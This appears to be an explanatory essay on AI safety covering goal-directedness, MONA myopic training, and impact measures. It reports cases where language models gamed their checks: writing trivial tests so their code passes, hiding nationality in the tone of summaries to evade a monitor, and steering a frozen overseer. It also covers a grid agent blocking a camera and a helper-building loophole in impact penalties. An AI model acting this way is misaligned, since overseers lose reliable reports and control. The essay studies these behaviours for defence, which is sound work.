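As m grows, S(m) gains options and loses none, so v(m) can't fall, whatever u is. Suppose €100 allows 3 outcomes and €1,000 allows those 3 and 9 more. If all rankings of the 12 outcomes are equally likely, the top-ranked outcome is one of the 9 new ones with probability 9/12. The larger balance is therefore better for three quarters of possible goals and makes no difference for the rest.

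Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in 2021. They showed that in environments with certain symmetries, the best policies for most reward functions keep more options open. Their proofs rely on counting options and don't need summaries or distance. Wentworth's argument could add an account of which variables goals compete over in a realistic world, which their proofs lack.

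To turn his remark into a theorem, someone would have to fill several gaps. The blanket has to be causal, so that intervening on X changes the outside world only through f(X), but the Telephone Theorem provides only statistical separation. The summary f(X) must also be much smaller than X, or controlling it amounts to controlling everything about X, and no theorem guarantees this either.

Most distant goals must also depend on f(X) to a noticeable degree. A pebble's temperature summarises what a distant observer can learn from its molecules, but few goals depend on it, so nobody competes to control it. The proof would also need a condition like the one for money, so that most goals favour the same values, and control would have to be scarce, so that one agent's control reduces another's. With these conditions in place, little of the result would come from the blanket itself.

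### Does looking further ahead make something more of an agent?

Wentworth makes distance a condition of agency. *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021) found that alignment researchers often make a similar connection between goals and long timescales. Richard Ngo, for instance, lists large scale among his criteria for goal-directedness, and Rohin Shah includes systems that care only about a supervisor's short-term preferences among his examples of AI designs that aren't goal-directed.

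Researchers outside alignment mostly don't connect having goals with long timescales. In Dennett's account and in cognitive neuroscience, a system that considers only the immediate consequences of its actions can still have goals. The literature review suggests that alignment researchers emphasise long timescales because of the dangers they worry about. A system that gathers resources for later use, or behaves well during training so that it can do something else afterwards, has to take later outcomes into account.

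*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, a post about the internal structure of systems with goals, draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. It leaves far-sightedness out of its definition on the grounds that far-sighted systems are more dangerous but not more goal-directed. A near-sighted program and a far-sighted one may have the same world model and the same search, and differ only in the discount factor γ, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a party thirty steps away counts for 4% of its value. With γ = 0.99, it counts for 74%.

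The example is a problem for treating distance as the dividing line between agents and other systems, because changing one stored number could move a program across the line. Distance may still be related to internal structure. A program that plans only one step ahead can often manage with simple rules, and the post raises the question of whether long-range or large-scale goals are more likely to produce explicit search inside a trained system. Shimi expected systems with this kind of internal structure to look ahead at least somewhat. Wentworth's conjecture about world models and search is a stronger version of that expectation. Nobody has proved it, but distance can be used as a measure of danger without a proof.

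### Training with a short horizon

If looking far ahead is dangerous and can be separated from having goals, developers might try to limit how far ahead a system looks. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed a training method for this purpose, called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward through an undesired strategy of several steps, none of which would be enough alone.

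In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action that leads to the highest total reward, including later rewards:

rᵢ + γ rᵢ₊₁ + γ² rᵢ₊₂ + …

With MONA, training considers only what the system receives for the current step:

rᵢ (immediate reward) + aᵢ (approval)

The approval aᵢ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In the party example, the planner would read each of the model's emails and score how much it was likely to help. The number of guests on the 30th would never affect the score of an email from the 2nd. The model can still learn to do things that help weeks later, but only if the planner can see why they should.

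Farquhar and colleagues describe the effect with a causal graph that includes the system's decisions and rewards. A system has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to a reward that counts in training. Such paths run through all later states and rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under MONA they reach only the current state, reward and approval. Training with MONA therefore doesn't encourage the system to set up a trick now to get more reward later, though it still encourages the system to mislead the overseer about the current step.

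### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In two of them, they trained the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the programming task, the model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An automatic judge rates whether the tests are correct, but not how thorough they are, and the model earns a reward if its program passes them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. With MONA, the model got a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on thorough tests it hadn't seen.

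The second task is to decide on loan applications without considering nationality. The model summarises an application, then decides from the summary alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances predict it only 70% of the time. Each right decision earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points.

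Ordinary training raised the model's performance above this limit, while the monitor found almost nothing. The model had learned to summarise the same facts more negatively for English applicants, whom the data marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA stayed at about the honest limit, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

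The third environment is a small grid in which a program pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the program should deliver only one. But the program earns 1 point for every box, minus 0.01 per move, and it can use one box to block the camera before pushing both in. Delivering one box in 6 moves would earn 0.94 points, while blocking the camera and delivering both in 20 moves would earn 1.80.

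With ordinary training, the program blocked the camera, but with MONA it delivered one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that in the released data from a version with a neural network, the rate of reward hacking was 91.5% with ordinary training and 0% with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues also started from a network that always blocked the camera, and training with MONA made it stop, so MONA does more than prevent a program from discovering the trick.

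The researchers also varied how many moves ahead the training looked in the grid. Longer horizons made the trick more common. When the approval was noisy, the program needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it still did the task honestly over a range of horizons. That range was wider when blocking the camera took more boxes. Developers of a real system wouldn't know how many moves the shortest trick takes, though, so they would have to guess conservatively.

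### What a short horizon costs

Almost by definition, MONA achieves less measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't optimise total reward. Some of the lost reward is worth having. In its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move (move 37) that looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to find such a move, if it could find it at all, because no overseer would have approved it beforehand.

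However, MONA can do better than simple imitation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the future reward an expert would obtain after each action, the trained system does at least as well as the expert in every state. With perfect approval it would be optimal. The experiments provide little evidence about how much performance MONA sacrifices in practice, because the strategies it avoided in all three environments were bad ones. Measuring that loss would require a task with some good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues intend MONA for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities and don't recommend it for current ones.

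The safety benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan task, the researchers let a second, frozen model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The trained model soon learned again to hint at nationality through tone, this time to influence the frozen model. If an overseer waits for the real outcome and bases the approval on it, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

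Heath replaced perfect approval in the camera environment with approval from trained classifiers, which a real overseer might have to rely on. In the best of these runs, the program never blocked the camera, but it did what it was supposed to do only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Longer training might help, since these were pilot runs of 768 to 3,072 training steps and the original experiments used about a million. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because the program usually failed to do anything useful.

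Even a short horizon gives no strict guarantee. Farquhar and colleagues give a small example where a program that looks one step ahead earns 91 points in total and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the second takes a reward that leads to a later loss. Similarly, a short-sighted system can take the first step of a long trick if that step happens to look good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for tricks.

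In the locked-account example, suppose ordinary training rewards the model in the evening if the cell shows 30. The morning's call to the help desk then gets part of the credit. MONA rewards the call only if the overseer approves of the call itself, so training no longer reinforces a plan of several steps for its eventual result. This protection depends on the size of a step. If a whole day's work counts as one step, training reinforces everything that led to the 30, including the call. Farquhar and colleagues therefore want steps to be too small for the system to do unacceptable damage within one of them. But a short horizon limits how many steps a plan can have, not how far each step reaches in space. A single web request, one of the natural steps they mention, can reach the other side of the world.

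MONA also changes only what training rewards. A model that already has a distant goal from an earlier stage of training may continue to pursue it.

### Penalising wide effects

Impact measures, an older approach, penalise a system for changing the world too much and leave its horizon unchanged. A crude version would compare the world after the system acts with the world if it had not acted. Chaos makes this comparison useless, because even a rock changes the weather on the other side of the Earth. Two better-known measures compare what the system is able to do before and after it acts. Untraceable changes in the air don't affect those abilities.

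Victoria Krakovna and colleagues introduced relative reachability in 2018. The system loses points for each state of the world that it could have reached by doing nothing now, but can no longer reach after its action:

penalty = average over states x of max(0, R₀(x) − R(x))

R₀(x) is how easily the system could reach x if it had done nothing, and R(x) is how easily it can reach x after acting. Suppose a robot can be in any of four corners of a room with a vase that is either intact or broken, which makes eight states. If the robot breaks the vase, it can no longer reach the four states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. If it only moves to another corner, it can move back, so the penalty is zero when we ignore the time this takes.

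Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed attainable utility preservation in 2019. It gives the system a set of additional goals and penalises any change in how well it could achieve them:

penalty = average over goals i of |Qᵢ(action) − Qᵢ(doing nothing)|

Qᵢ is the value the system could obtain if it pursued goal i from then on. Since the formula takes the absolute difference, gaining abilities is penalized as much as losing them. If access to a bank account raises the attainable value of every additional goal from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty is 0.3. This directly discourages the power-gathering that makes distant goals dangerous. In small grid worlds, programs avoided many side effects even when the additional goals were chosen at random.

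Both measures need a default to compare against, much as bits of optimisation need a reference distribution. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the default is a world in which the robot never acted, the vase would have broken, so the robot can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on.

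In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli moved beyond small grids and tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a set of puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life. One additional goal, generated at random from a compressed description of the puzzle, was enough to reduce side effects while the program still did its task. In the same year, Stuart Armstrong pointed out a loophole. A system can keep its own abilities the same as if it had done nothing, while building a helper that makes large changes, and the penalty stays small.

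The two measures can treat the locked account differently. If the model can get the account unlocked with another call, it hasn't lost access to any state, so relative reachability doesn't penalise the lockout. The colleague has lost access, but the formula counts only what the model can reach. Attainable utility preservation may penalise the lockout, because the model can now achieve more goals that involve the spreadsheet. The size of the penalty depends on whether the additional goals used in the measure include any of that kind.

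A third approach limits the strength of the system's choices. Shimi, Campolo and Collman discuss Jessica Taylor's quantilizers, which take the actions that some base distribution would produce, rank them by a utility function, and choose at random among the best few per cent instead of picking the best one. If a quantilizer chooses from the best share q, each action becomes at most 1/q times as likely as in the base distribution. The KL divergence between the quantilizer's distribution and the base distribution is log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for the best 1%. Since bits of optimisation can't increase with distance, the same limit applies to every target, near or far, relative to what the base distribution would have brought about.

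The limit also covers the means. If the base distribution consists of emails and calls that ordinary assistants make, and one in a million of them deceives a help desk, the chance that the quantilizer deceives one is at most one in ten thousand for each choice. But the risk adds up over many choices. In the worst case, we should expect one such deception after ten thousand choices, which a system that sends thousands of messages a day would make within a week. Farquhar and colleagues add that tuning the share and setting the correct distribution are difficult. The calculation also assumes that dangerous actions are rare in the base distribution, which someone would have to check.
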